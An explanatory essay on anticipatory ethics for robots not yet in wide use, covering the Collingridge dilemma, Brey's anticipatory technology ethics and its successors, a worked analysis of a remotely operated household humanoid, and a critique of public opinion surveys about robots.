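# Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Robots and the Criticisms of It

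## What is anticipatory ethics, and why apply it to robots before they are in use?

Anticipatory ethics is the study, before a technology is in general use, of the moral issues it may raise. Its practitioners, many of them philosophers, want their findings to influence how engineers design the technology or how governments regulate it. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), the philosopher Philip Brey defined emerging technology as technology still largely in research and development, with laboratory prototypes and experimental applications but few or no serious products that ordinary people use. In *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017), he added that it rests on new concepts and techniques and that people expect it to have large economic and social effects. His examples included personal and service robots, synthetic biology and augmented reality. He contrasted these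 with entrenched technologies, such as cars, antibiotics and nuclear power.

Someone judging a product already on sale can draw on evidence. Internet users, for example, encountered many of the internet's moral problems themselves, and ethicists could start from those. A researcher studying robot vacuum cleaners can find out what data the machines send to the manufacturer and what owners complain about. For an emerging technology, ethicists have only research programmes, prototypes and company plans from which to project the devices and their uses. During basic research, nobody may know what devices will result. Once development begins, there are designs to examine, but it remains unclear which ones people will accept and how they will use them. Brey conceded that ethicists can make better informed judgments about entrenched technology. In his account, the field turned to emerging technology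 because of one large advantage, the chance to intervene early.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows enough about its effects then to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become part of industry and daily habit, and changing it is slow and expensive.

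A household robot may face a chore it has not learned. Its designers can let a company employee look through the cameras and steer the robot, or they can restrict it to chores it manages alone. Switching between these options is easy during design, but nobody knows then how a family behaves when a stranger can see into the kitchen, or whether the family will soon forget the stranger is there. Ten years later, researchers could answer both questions by visiting homes. By then the company may have hired hundreds of operators and trained its software on their recordings, and the robot's price may depend on keeping the remote service. Removing the remote view would mean rebuilding the product and much of the business.

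The product page for *NEO*, a humanoid robot sold by the company 1X, offers a mode in which an employee remotely supervises complex chores at scheduled times. According to The Robot Report, when 1X opened orders it promised safeguards that included zones of the home the robot will never enter and a way to blur the faces of people it meets. 1X had to guess which safeguards to choose because no customer had yet lived with the robot, though these may turn out to be the right ones.

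Anticipatory ethics addresses the first half of the dilemma by trying to supply knowledge early. Another school addresses the second half by trying to keep a technology changeable for longer. Its best-known proposal comes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who in 2015 suggested treating the introduction of a technology as a social experiment. As Brey explains it, people usually can't tell in advance whether a technology is acceptable, so they ask instead whether it is acceptable to experiment with it in society. Van de Poel set thirteen conditions for a responsible experiment, including that the experimenters contain hazards as far as they reasonably can, inform the people involved, exclude or protect vulnerable subjects, and get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. Developers then introduce the technology in small steps so that they can learn and adjust. A home robot trial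 in a few hundred households could in principle meet these conditions, and it would produce evidence that forecasting can't.

### How the field developed

Collingridge had described the problem but hadn't given ethicists a procedure for dealing with it. In 2006, Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed one of the first, called ethical technology assessment. They wanted ethicists to stay in close contact with developers and to check a technology repeatedly as it took shape, without trying to predict far ahead. They supplied a checklist of nine issues, including privacy, sustainability, and questions of control and power. Brey thought the approach was workable but vague about what to ask developers. He also thought the checklist was too short because it omitted autonomy, human dignity and informed consent.

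Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, was the main test case in those years because governments were funding it heavily while it still had few products. In 2007 Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip observed that the moral arguments about it followed the same patterns as arguments about earlier technologies, and they catalogued the recurring promises, objections and replies. Alfred Nordmann's critique of speculative ethics, the best-known attack on anticipatory ethics, came out of the same debates.

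Marianne Boenink, Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding argued in 2010 that a technology can change the moral beliefs by which people judge it, a process now called technomoral change. For instance, people surrounded by devices that collect personal information may come to care less about privacy. An ethicist who judges a device of 2040 by today's standards may therefore be using standards that its users no longer hold. The three wrote scenarios in which technology and morality develop together. Brey objected that such scenarios describe the controversies likely to arise, whereas the ethicist's task is to find the issues that matter, including those the public never notices.

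The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson used the name "anticipatory ethics" in a 2011 chapter on software agents, programs that act with little human control. She was concerned that the way people talk about such programs during development can affect who is held accountable for them later. Brey published his own version, anticipatory technology ethics (ATE), the following year. It examines a technology, the devices built from it, and the uses of those devices as separate levels.

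Robots had entered this literature by then. ETICA, a European project on emerging information technologies, included them among its cases around 2010, and from 2017 Brey led SIENNA, an EU-funded project that analysed the ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics. The reasoning has since spread beyond philosophy. *给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (2026) ("More patience for robots entering the home"), a November commentary in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, makes an argument similar to Collingridge's: companies should set limits on data collection and emotional involvement when they define a product, rather than patch them in after something goes wrong.

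### Generic and forecasting approaches

An ethicist who starts early has to decide how much to guess about how a technology will develop. Brey distinguished two approaches. In the generic approach, the ethicist judges only the features a technology will have however it develops. For example, nuclear power was going to produce radioactive waste whatever reactors engineers built, so people could discuss the waste before the first plant opened. Similarly, a robot that moves among people has to detect them, so any robot that works in a home will take in information about the people who live there, whatever its design or price. The ethicist can therefore raise the matter of privacy without predicting how the robot will be built.

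Ethicists who take the forecasting approach project particular devices and uses and then judge them. The projections come from futures studies, a field whose methods include scenarios, trend analysis and the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a scenario set in an overcrowded public care home in 2036. Humanoid robots carry food and laundry, make beds and hand coffee to frail residents, and the human staff finally have time to talk to the people they look after. The scene can lead an ethicist to questions they would not think of by considering sensors alone, such as whether a resident may refuse to let a robot into the room. It also assumes that the home can spend money on robots and still keep its staff, when it might instead dismiss half of them. Much of the moral verdict depends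 on which of these happens, and the robot's design does not determine that.

Generic analysis is reliable but identifies few issues, while forecasting identifies many more but may be wrong about all of them. Brey preferred forecasting, but only to the extent that forecasts can be reliable. Five years later he acknowledged that foresight studies "have often been completely off", and that they tend to be more reliable for the next one to five years than for thirty years ahead. A forecast about a care home in 2036 falls between those two ranges. The ETICA researchers set out to forecast but did less of it than they intended. Brey found that they gave most of their space on robotics to generic issues and examined only a few types of robot in detail.

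### What robots add to the problem

Some of the moral issues with robots are the same as with any software that collects data or makes decisions. Others are specific to robots, most obviously those that arise because a robot has a body. NEO weighs just under 66 pounds and can reportedly lift up to 154, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. The commentator in *People's Daily* pointed out that to bring someone a cup of water, a robot has to recognise the cup, grasp it, avoid obstacles, control its force and hand the cup over, and that a mistake at any step may injure somebody. A robot can also do harm by failing to act. If an old person falls and the robot raises no alarm, someone has to bear responsibility, and the commentator wanted companies and regulators to decide who that is before the robots arrive.

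A household robot also carries its cameras into bedrooms and bathrooms. One model in development, Voxel, will tell its owners where it last saw their keys, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the newsletter The Rundown Robotics. To do that, it presumably has to keep some record of what lies around the home. Developers improve robots with data, but they cannot gather as much of it in homes as in factories because home life is private, as the *People's Daily* commentator pointed out. Privacy can therefore conflict with safety, since people have most reason to refuse the recordings that would make a home robot less clumsy.

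The manner of a social robot, one built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression, can also invite attachment, and some companies use this as a selling point. AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) includes the pitch that the robot "will love you unconditionally". Voxel's makers have taken advice on its personality from a former Pixar animator. The commentator in *People's Daily* warned that humanlike voices and faces can easily make old people and children emotionally dependent, and proposed that relatives or guardians give informed consent and that every robot have a one-touch off switch.

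These features make the Collingridge dilemma harder in one respect. After a robot is sold, a software update can change its voice, its rules on storing data, or the maximum force of its arms, but it can't make the body lighter or move the cameras. The company has to make those hardware decisions early, when the least is known.

### Household robots in late 2026

A few humanoids already work in homes. In July 2026 the startup Tau Robotics began hiring out robot cleaners in San Francisco at $30 an hour to applicants it selects (ABC News, *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). Maule's *Have your say* says the pilot is open to 1,000 homes, and notes that the Chinese firm UniX AI has announced commercial deliveries of Panther, a wheeled humanoid that makes beds and cooks breakfast. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, told ABC News that current AI cannot fully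 control a humanoid, so a person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that the robots could do anything close to a useful job, since even picking objects up off the floor is still difficult. Koch replied that the robots already vacuum and wipe counters fairly well.

Other companies have opened orders for robots that most buyers will not receive for some time. 1X charges $20,000 for NEO, or $499 a month, and planned to begin deliveries in the United States in 2026 and in other countries from 2027. Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, in the autumn, but it now aims to deliver to customers in late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists the hands, durability and AI as obstacles. The Chinese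 carmaker XPeng plans to release its IRON humanoid to the public in the second quarter of 2027 at more than 300,000 yuan, about $45,000. About 98% of planned production will go to commercial partners, according to *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026). Tuesday Labs takes $200 deposits on its Voxel robot for delivery in 2028 or later, and the robot still needs a major hardware redesign.

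Homes account for little of the recent growth in humanoid shipments. According to Counterpoint Research figures on the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 over the year to that point, and theme parks, shops and other public venues drove most of the increase.

"Before deployment" therefore means different things for different robots. An ethicist could still argue with Tuesday Labs about where Voxel's cameras should go. It is probably too late to do that for the current NEO, although 1X can still change who may look through the cameras and what data it keeps. Tau's customers can describe what it is like to have a humanoid in the kitchen, but a person steers that robot, so they may have learned little about living with a later version that acts alone.

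Tau's arrangement also shows that the generic approach can mislead, because a household robot need not be autonomous. The ETICA researchers treated responsibility for autonomous behaviour as one of the general issues of robotics. An ethicist who assumed, plausibly, that any household robot must be autonomous would have prepared for a machine making its own decisions and overlooked the worker in another building who watches through its cameras.

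Critics object to anticipatory ethics on three grounds. First, they say it is speculative and directs moral attention to devices that may never exist. Second, they say a narrow group of academics, engineers and companies leads the work and decides which futures deserve examination. Third, they argue that researchers who turn to the public for guidance can learn what people want, but that this cannot settle what a community should want.

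## How does an anticipatory analysis of a robot proceed?

Brey's anticipatory technology ethics (ATE) begins with describing a technology and ends with advising the people who build or regulate it. The analyst describes the technology at three levels, forecasts what companies will make from it and how people will use those products, compares these descriptions with a list of moral values, and weighs the problems that turn up. Brey took much of this from three methods that other researchers published between 2006 and 2010, and designed ATE to fix the faults he saw in them.

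How much an analyst must guess depends on when the analysis starts. The philosopher James Moor divided a technology's life into an introduction stage, when devices are few and expensive; a permeation stage, when prices fall and users multiply; and a power stage, when the technology affects most people. Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, added an earlier research and development stage, because ethicists can begin before any device exists. Household humanoids have now reached Moor's introduction stage, so an analyst can examine real machines but must still guess how millions of owners would use them.

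### The methods Brey built on

In Palm and Hansson's ethical technology assessment, the ethicist learns from the engineers what features the technology will have, and draws on technology assessment, an established field that studies how new technologies affect industry, the environment and society. The ethicist then compares those features with accepted moral principles and tells the designers about any conflict, using a nine-item checklist, which includes gender, minorities and justice, as a reminder. Brey objected that the method is vague, that the list is short, and that the method considers only the near future. An ethicist who reviews each new prototype of a robot hand will notice that it pinches, but may never ask what happens to paid cleaners once the hand works.

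Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding looked much further ahead with their techno-ethical scenarios. A scenario writer first describes the technology and the moral beliefs, practices and laws that now bear on it. The writer then forecasts the arguments people will have about it, using NEST-ethics, Swierstra and Rip's catalogue of arguments about new and emerging science and technology (NEST). The writer lists what promoters promise and what critics are likely to object: that the technology won't work, violates rights, distributes benefits unfairly, or makes for a worse life. The writer also works out the replies to each objection. For a care robot, promoters might promise that it will free nurses to talk to residents. Critics might answer that managers will dismiss the nurses, and promoters might reply that there are too few nurses to hire anyway.

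In the last step, the author judges which resolution of the argument is most plausible and writes the story of how technology and morals develop up to that point. The three did this for medical experiments on humans, in a scenario set in Dutch society between 2010 and 2030. Brey valued the method's long view and attention to argument, but thought predicting a controversy was different from finding a real moral issue.

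ETICA, the European project on emerging information technologies, came closest to what Brey wanted, and ATE keeps its stages of identification, evaluation and governance. To identify issues, the ETICA researchers read government papers, scientific articles and companies' published visions of the future. They also ran a bibliometric analysis, a statistical search for technologies and moral terms that tend to occur together in academic writing. They entered the results in a matrix of technologies and issues, ranked the issues in the evaluation stage, and advised policymakers on them in the governance stage. *Enhancement of Ethical Frameworks and Outline of Detailed Ethics Framework* (Bhalla, Cannizzaro and colleagues, 2023) lists the concerns that ETICA attached to robotics, including surveillance through sensors, robot autonomy, robot responsibility, robot rights, and the possibility that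 machines will overtake humankind. The list also includes telepresence, in which a person acts through a robot from somewhere else, although the accompanying definition describes robots as machines that operate autonomously.

Brey doubted that much of this was futures research, since most of the texts came from ethics and computer science journals and their authors had used no forecasting method. He also rejected the team's assumption that the general discussion of future technologies gives as reliable a picture as anyone can get. He wanted analysts to check each prediction and the method behind it before basing an ethical argument on it, though he granted that the ETICA team had done some checking. A search of existing texts is also limited to issues that somebody has already written about.

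### The three levels of ATE

At the technology level, the analyst studies a collection of techniques that share a purpose, a domain or certain features, without considering what anyone will build with them. The collection can be robotics as a whole or one branch of it. At the artifact level, the analyst studies what engineers make with the techniques, such as humanoid or industrial robots. Brey also included procedures at this level, such as irradiating food. At the application level, the analyst specifies some of the context: who uses the artifact, for what purpose, where, or for how long. One service robot may do household chores, assist a disabled person or work in a factory, and Brey counted these as different applications. As the analyst specifies more of the context, they can identify more specific issues.

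Brey expected moral issues to have different sources at each level. The examples in the table are his.

| Level | Source of the issue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | An inherent feature | Genetic engineering alters DNA, which some people think violates the natural order |
| Technology | A consequence of nearly every product | Nuclear energy produces radioactive waste |
| Technology | A risk in developing it further | Nanorobotics might lead to robots that copy themselves without limit |
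| Artifact | An inherent feature | A video game contains scenes that degrade human beings |
| Artifact | A consequence of nearly every use | A petrol car emits greenhouse gases |
| Artifact | A risk in using it | Service providers and others can track a smartphone's owner |
| Application | The purpose itself | Doctors use in vitro fertilisation to help older women become pregnant |
| Application | A side effect on users | Violent computer games may make some players more aggressive |
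| Application | A side effect on other people | A factory's toxic emissions harm its neighbours |

An issue at the technology level is more general than issues at the other levels but may matter less. Brey thought that any fundamental problem with nuclear technology itself was probably less important than the specific problems of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.

### Where the forecasts come from

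Engineers supply most of what the analyst needs at the technology level, since they know which techniques exist and which ones their colleagues are working on. They know less about which products will sell or how owners will use them. So for artifacts and applications, Brey told the analyst to start from existing forecasts and then question a wider group of experts, including historians and sociologists of technology and marketers. He allowed policy papers, company studies and even science fiction as sources of ideas, provided someone then checks whether the ideas are feasible. If these sources yield too little, ethicists have to make their own forecasts. Brey expected them to do some forecasting anyway, because general forecasts may not examine abuse or effects on particular social groups in enough detail.

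Forecasters may also predict different robots depending on what they start from. Some start from technical trends and ask what new devices these will make possible. Others start from a setting, such as the home or the hospital, and ask what would be useful there. A forecaster who starts from progress in walking machines may predict a humanoid, while one who starts from an old person's need to get out of bed may predict a motorised bed. Ideally, the analyst predicts, for each area of life, which products people will want and manufacturers will be able to supply, and when. Brey acknowledged that many studies would lack the time and money for this.

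### How the analyst finds and weighs the issues

In the identification stage, the analyst compares each description with moral values. A value such as privacy is too abstract to compare directly, so the analyst first translates it into checkable conditions. Brey described information privacy as the right to control access to information about oneself, and the condition is that people can actually exercise this control. For a home robot, the analyst would ask whether residents can find out what it has recorded and stop others from seeing the recordings. If they probably can't, the robot has a privacy issue.

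Brey's checklist is much longer than Palm and Hansson's. Under harms and risks, it lists bodily injury, pain, psychological harm, and damage to human capabilities, society or the environment. The rights include freedom, dignity, privacy, property, and autonomy, which covers informed consent and accountability. The justice heading covers discrimination and the distribution of goods and risks, including between rich and poor countries and between generations. The last heading, well-being and the common good, ranges from happiness and friendship to democracy and cultural diversity.

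He warned that every checklist is incomplete. His example was the proposal that advanced robots should have rights, which most checklists would omit. The analyst should therefore also read the ethical literature on the technology and examine particular devices without the list, relying on the moral views of the people the devices affect or on the analyst's own intuitions.

Brey illustrated the levels with ambient intelligence, meaning surroundings full of networked sensors and chips that respond to the people in them. At the technology level, he cited the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich, who had found four features that bear on privacy: such systems are everywhere, people don't notice them, they sense what people do, and they amplify memory. At the artifact level, a device's ability to recognise emotions is itself a threat to privacy. Another issue appears only at the application level.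 A device may ask for its user's consent before it acts, but a young child cannot give informed consent.

During evaluation, the analyst considers how important each issue is, how likely it is to become significant in society, and where values conflict. An analyst using Brey's approach would ask how serious the loss of privacy from behavioural profiling is, what the arguments are for and against permitting it, and whether more privacy would reduce security or well-being.

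The analyst may then turn the results into advice, though Brey made this step optional. One kind is design feedback for engineers. For ambient intelligence, the analyst could recommend that devices store less personal data and encrypt what they keep. Engineers can carry out such advice with the help of value-sensitive design, a method for building moral values into technical work. The analyst can also assign responsibilities, saying what designers, retailers, officials and users each ought to do about an issue, or recommend regulations to policymakers.

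### SIENNA's analysis of robots

Jansen, Brey and colleagues (2019) applied this kind of analysis to robots in *Ethical Analysis of AI and Robotics Technologies*, a report for the SIENNA project. They looked twenty years ahead, with most emphasis on the next five to ten. They thought a longer horizon would make the work too speculative and a shorter one would leave too little to anticipate. They consulted experts, foresight studies and the ethical literature, while others in the project ran its surveys and citizen panels separately.

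They used the same levels as ATE but called them general issues, products, and application domains. In the general part they examined the aims of robotics, such as efficiency and robot autonomy, and then its basic techniques of sensing, movement and control. They also listed ten general implications and risks. People might lose control of robots or misuse them, and robots might threaten privacy, autonomy, safety and jobs. The list also includes human obsolescence, human mistreatment, whether robots should have rights, and who is responsible for what a robot does.

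At the product level, the team distinguished ten types of robot: humanoids, social robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, telerobotic systems (which people operate from a distance), exoskeletons, biohybrid robots, swarms, microrobots, and collaborative robots that work alongside human labourers. Each type raised its own issues. People may trust a humanoid too much or feel misplaced empathy for it, and a child or a person with a cognitive impairment may mistake it for a human being. Telerobots may reduce contact between people and harm operators' psychological well-being. The team then went through ten application domains, from transport and defence to healthcare and companionship, and considered user groups such as children, elderly people and disabled people.

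Even with this many categories, some robots don't fit neatly into one. A humanoid with a remote operator is both a humanoid and a telerobot, and the combination creates its most distinctive problem, which is that people may trust its friendly face while a stranger watches them through the robot. Housework also has no domain of its own in the robotics part of the analysis, and the smart home appears only among the applications of AI.

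Jansen and colleagues set out the values at stake and the arguments on each side, but deliberately did not say which robots or uses were morally wrong. They left recommendations to later reports. One of these, SIENNA's *An Ethical framework for the development and use of AI and robotics*, proposes that developers build ethical guidelines into every stage of their work. It adapts this approach, called Ethics by Design, to three development methods that engineers already use, including Agile, in which software teams work in short cycles.

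### ATE Plus and the comparison of frameworks

TechEthos, an EU project that ran from 2021 to 2023, also started from ATE. Its researchers studied climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality, which includes virtual reality, so their experience bears on robots only indirectly. In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) reported four gaps in ATE. It made some of the foresight work optional. It relied mainly on experts and gave the public no fixed role. It did not explain how the choice of time horizon affects the results. It concentrated on harm, so it could not properly address how a technology's benefits and burdens would be distributed. The team also had trouble telling where one level ended and the next began.

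The complaint about benefits is only partly fair. Brey's checklist includes happiness, friendship and the just distribution of goods. But in his identification stage, the analyst asks whether a technology is likely to damage these. An analyst who followed the instructions literally would not record that a robot lets a disabled man live alone.

The revised version is called ATE Plus. It replaces the three levels with a longer series, from families of technologies through single technologies and techniques to applications and use cases. It also replaces likely futures with plausible ones. Umbrello and colleagues argued that calling a future likely raises the questions of who thinks so, on what evidence and with what motives. They wanted the analyst to write several contrasting, internally consistent scenarios and use them to draw out different people's moral views. They also spoke of desirable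 and undesirable effects, since groups may disagree about which is which.

An ATE Plus analysis has six steps. The analyst first describes the technology and its uses, then examines the philosophical questions it raises (for virtual reality, whether material reality is preferable to virtual), and then lists the values at stake. Fourth, the analyst looks for familiar stories, such as "the rich get richer, the poor get poorer", that influence people's judgment even when they don't state them. The fifth step is an ethnographic study of developers and other important parties, which the TechEthos team had to conduct online because of the pandemic. The last step is to write design questions. For example, the team asked who profits when an extended-reality system changes its users' behaviour.

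These changes bring in more points of view, but they also give up likelihood, which helps an analyst using ATE decide which issues deserve attention first. Scenarios that are all merely plausible don't help with that choice. The new version also gives little guidance on time horizons. Umbrello and colleagues proposed to fill that gap by accepting that some moral reasoning will remain opaque, but this doesn't tell an analyst whether to look five years ahead or twenty. TechEthos used twenty years in its own scenario workshops.

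Other members of the project later compared ATE Plus with alternative frameworks. In *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies*, Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues (2025) named nine frameworks, among them ATE, its three predecessors, and the ethical matrix, a grid from food and agriculture that shows how a decision affects each party. They applied eight criteria, including whether organisations had adopted a framework, whether it was forward-looking, and whether it suited a broad range of technologies.

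They combined ATE Plus with two other approaches. They used methods from futures studies such as backcasting, in which planners imagine a desirable future and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They also followed David Wright's ethical impact assessment in emphasizing consultation with the people a technology affects. Brey had judged Wright's method better suited to concrete projects with known specifications than to technologies that were still uncertain.

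The combined framework, TEAeM, includes two steps that ATE lacks. The analyst later checks whether developers changed anything because of the analysis. The analyst also considers the harm that could follow if people do not use the technology. For home robots, this would mean counting the falls and missed meals of people who have nobody to help them.

The comparison is weak evidence that the chosen frameworks work best. Bhalla and colleagues relied on the literature and expert advice, and did not run several frameworks on the same technology to see which found more ethical issues. They also worked on the project that had produced ATE Plus. They acknowledged that nobody had tested or adopted TEAeM in industry.

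### An illustration: the household humanoid with a remote operator

The analysis below is an illustration, not a published study. It concerns a humanoid robot that tidies, loads the dishwasher and folds laundry by itself. When the robot gets stuck, a company employee sees through its cameras and steers it remotely.

1X's NEO works partly this way. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the operators wear virtual-reality headsets. The newsletter AI News adds that the owner must consent each time an operator connects, that the owner can end the session at any time, and that lights on the robot's ears change colour while the operator is in control. OODA Loop noted that 1X had not specified which tasks NEO would do entirely by itself at launch.

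At the technology level, the analyst studies telerobotics, the techniques for operating a machine from a distance, and ignores what the machine looks like. The machine has to send pictures to its operator and receive commands back, so anyone who breaks into the connection can watch the room the machine is in and move things there. The connection may also fail while the machine is holding something. After an accident, nobody may know whether the operator or the software was in control. Surgical and bomb-disposal robots raise the same issues. These issues are reasons for designers to encrypt the connection, verify each operator's identity, make the machine stop safely when the signal drops, and log who or what is in control at each moment in a record the company cannot alter.

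The artifact level adds issues that come from the humanoid body. People near a bomb-disposal robot generally know that somebody is steering it. A humanoid may look the same whether software or a stranger is using its cameras, so a resident may undress or quarrel in front of it without realizing that someone is watching. Designers could put a warning light on the same circuit as the video link, so that no software fault can switch it off while someone is watching. Because the robot walks from room to room with cameras at about head height, the operator can also see letters on the table and open laptops. Designers could send the operator a reduced picture that shows the object to pick up and blurs the rest. A remote worker may also misjudge how hard the arm is pressing, so designers could set a force limit that the operator cannot override. Merritt reported in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot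 will do your household chores for you* (2026) that NEO has a soft body and moves slowly. These features should make such mistakes less dangerous.

At the application level, suppose a man buys the robot for his mother, who has dementia and lives alone. He schedules the sessions and gives consent. She sees a light change colour and does not know what it means. The analyst would not find this problem by studying the machine, because it does not arise when the same robot works for a healthy adult who bought it and lives alone. Designers could have the robot announce in plain words that a person is about to look through it, and give the mother a way to refuse that her son cannot disable. If his real purpose is to watch her, that purpose is itself in question, and the company could decide not to offer buyers a live view. Visitors and paid carers have not consented to the sessions, so the robot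 could pause when someone unfamiliar comes in.

An ATE analysis covers users and other people the technology affects, and the operator does not clearly belong to either group. An operator may see the mother fall, or see a carer hit her. The control screen therefore needs a way to call for help, and the operator needs to know what to report and to whom. Engineers can build the call button, but the duty to report belongs to the governance stage, where lawmakers may have to settle it. Operators who witness such events may also need counselling and the right to end a session.

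In the evaluation stage, some of these design changes turn out to conflict. An operator who sees people only as blurs may steer the robot into someone or fail to notice that someone has collapsed. A robot that pauses whenever a visitor arrives may leave a broken glass on the floor. Residents may want to know who is looking at them, while a commentary in The Robot Report urged 1X to protect its operators' anonymity. According to Road to VR, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, presents privacy as a sliding scale on which NEO works better the more data its users give up. This leaves the trade-off to the customer, who in the mother's case is not the person on camera.

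### Judgements the procedure leaves to the analyst

The illustration assumed that people will keep steering household robots. If software takes over within two years, the problems of remote operation are temporary, and a company might reasonably accept imperfect safeguards. But the commentary in The Robot Report recommended that 1X make remote work its business, with operators running robots in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities from miles away. If 1X did that, the problems would be permanent, and the analyst would also have to consider the operators' wages and working hours. Under ATE, the analyst consults experts, but Goldberg and Koch disagree even about whether today's humanoids can do a useful job, and Koch has a service to sell, so the analyst has to decide whom to believe.

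The choice of values also affects which issues an analyst finds. Brey wanted the checklist to contain values that are widely accepted in society and in ethics, but thought an analyst might for some purposes use a specifically European, Asian, conservative or Christian list. His own list has no separate entry for pay or working conditions. An analyst using a trade union's list would probably start with the operator, while someone going through Brey's item by item might consider the household at length and reach the operator only under broad headings such as psychological harm or human rights.

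Ranking is harder still, because Brey named the things to consider but gave no rule for combining them. Suppose there is a very small chance that an intruder will take over the robot and injure a child, and a near certainty that operators will sometimes see residents undressed. An analyst who multiplies severity by probability could put either problem first, depending on the figures, which are mostly guesses for a robot that few people have lived with. Another analyst might put privacy first whatever the probabilities, on the ground that nobody may watch people undressed without their consent. Jansen and colleagues could leave such disagreements open because they issued no verdicts, but a designer has to decide how much of the room the operator will see.

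## What do surveys about future robots measure?

Brey suggested that analysts could draw on the moral views of the people a device affects. A household robot may affect millions of people, few of whom have met one. Researchers who want many opinions quickly usually run a survey. They describe a robot in a sentence or two, or show a picture or video, and then ask whether people find it acceptable, would feel comfortable with it or intend to use it. The same person may answer each question differently. A woman may find it acceptable for her neighbours to own a humanoid, feel uneasy when she meets it on the stairs, and have no wish to buy one.

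Her answers also depend on what she imagines. In *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019), participants watched a 16-second animation of a robot opening a refrigerator, looking inside and closing it. Some read that their sister was operating the robot to see their remodelled kitchen. Others read that the operator was a home appraiser they had spoken to once by phone. The robot did the same thing in both versions, so a consistent difference between the groups' answers would have to come from the description.

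### Eleven countries by telephone

Brey's SIENNA project ran one of the largest surveys on robots. *Public views on artificial intelligence and robots* (Hamlyn, Brey and colleagues, 2019) reports that the European Union paid for the survey and that the research company Kantar telephoned at least 1,000 adults in each of 11 countries in March and April 2019. Interviewers described robots as machines that perform tasks by themselves, such as surgery or cleaning the house. They then asked whether it would be okay for robots in workplaces and public places to "look and behave like human beings".

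On average across the countries, 29% agreed and 52% disagreed. South Korea was the only country where more people agreed (52%) than disagreed (25%). In France, 17% agreed and 69% disagreed. Only 12% overall found it acceptable to have a robot as a romantic partner. Most people expected intelligent machines, meaning robots and AI together, to increase inequality (61%) and reduce people's control over their own decisions (55%). Even so, 46% felt positive about the machines' overall impact on their country and 30% felt negative.

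A robot designer would find the first result hard to use because the question combines looks and behaviour and leaves out homes. Someone who wants a robot to talk naturally but not to have a human face cannot answer it accurately. The 46% may depend partly on the order of the questions, since people gave their overall rating only after thinking about inequality and loss of control. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* explains that thoughts and feelings from one question can carry over into the next answer.

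Time also limited the survey, as the typical respondent spent 4.2 minutes on robots and AI. Kantar tested draft questions on ten people in each of three countries, and the team concluded that some planned topics were too complex for the public's current understanding. This is a serious loss for an ethicist, because many moral issues are complicated. Explaining the case of the mother with dementia and the remote operator could take the whole four minutes.

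Kantar dialled numbers at random, but only 2% to 8% of calls to eligible numbers produced a completed interview. In South Korea, 76% of respondents had a degree, compared with 36% of the population. Kantar gave less weight to answers from over-represented groups to correct for education, age and sex. It could not correct for interest in robots, because there are no population figures for that interest.

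In a foreword to the report, Brey warned readers not to over-interpret the results and wrote that they could inform policy questions but not answer them. He was less cautious in the University of Twente's *People prefer robots that look different from them*, where he said that most people accept robots and AI but dislike human-like features. The survey supports his claim about human-like features but not his claim about acceptance, since fewer than half of respondents were positive and nobody asked them whether they accepted robots in general.

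### Surveys about robots in the home

Other researchers have asked about narrower groups of robots. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* describes a Japanese study of home-care robots, published online in September 2025 and funded by Japan's education ministry and the university. The team, led by the nursing professor Sayuri Suwa, surveyed 4,890 people and reported results from 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 robot developers. They asked "Would you like to use a home-care robot when receiving care yourself?" and also asked about using one to care for a relative. People under 65 and those who followed news about robots were the most willing. The university describes the public as generally open to the robots but does not give the percentage who said yes.

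It reports that about 80% of users would share information such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share it with robotics companies. These answers are probably better informed than answers about robots, because people already have experience confiding in doctors and giving data to companies.

In the Chiba survey, women were slightly more positive than men, whereas most Western surveys find the opposite. In SIENNA's survey, 36% of men and 22% of women accepted human-like robots, and the University of Oxford's *Men more willing than women to accept robot care in old age* (2024) reports a similar difference in data from 28 European countries. Japanese women may have different views, or the word "robot" may have meant something different to them. In *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care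 robots*, which covered Japan, Ireland and Finland, researchers told respondents that "robot" included devices and systems that monitor older people, so a respondent could have agreed to use a robot while thinking of a fall sensor.

Pictures reduce this uncertainty but create other problems. For *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (2025), Radka, Layne and Cakmak used AI to generate images of robots helping older people with eight tasks. For each task, one image showed the same humanoid, and the other showed a machine made for that task, such as a stairlift or a robot vacuum cleaner. The researchers recruited 76 people in the United States and Britain through a website that pays people to take part in studies.

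In the first study, 40 people chose between the two robots for each task. More than half preferred the special-purpose machine for medication, getting around, stairs and vacuuming. Dressing was the only task for which more than half chose the humanoid. For all the tasks together, 45% preferred a set of special-purpose robots, 37.5% preferred one humanoid, and the rest would take either. In the second study, 36 people could also reject a robot. Depending on the task, about 17% to 56% found the humanoid unacceptable. With samples this small, the exact percentages mean little, but the differences between tasks are large enough to suggest that "Do you want a humanoid at home?" is too general a question.

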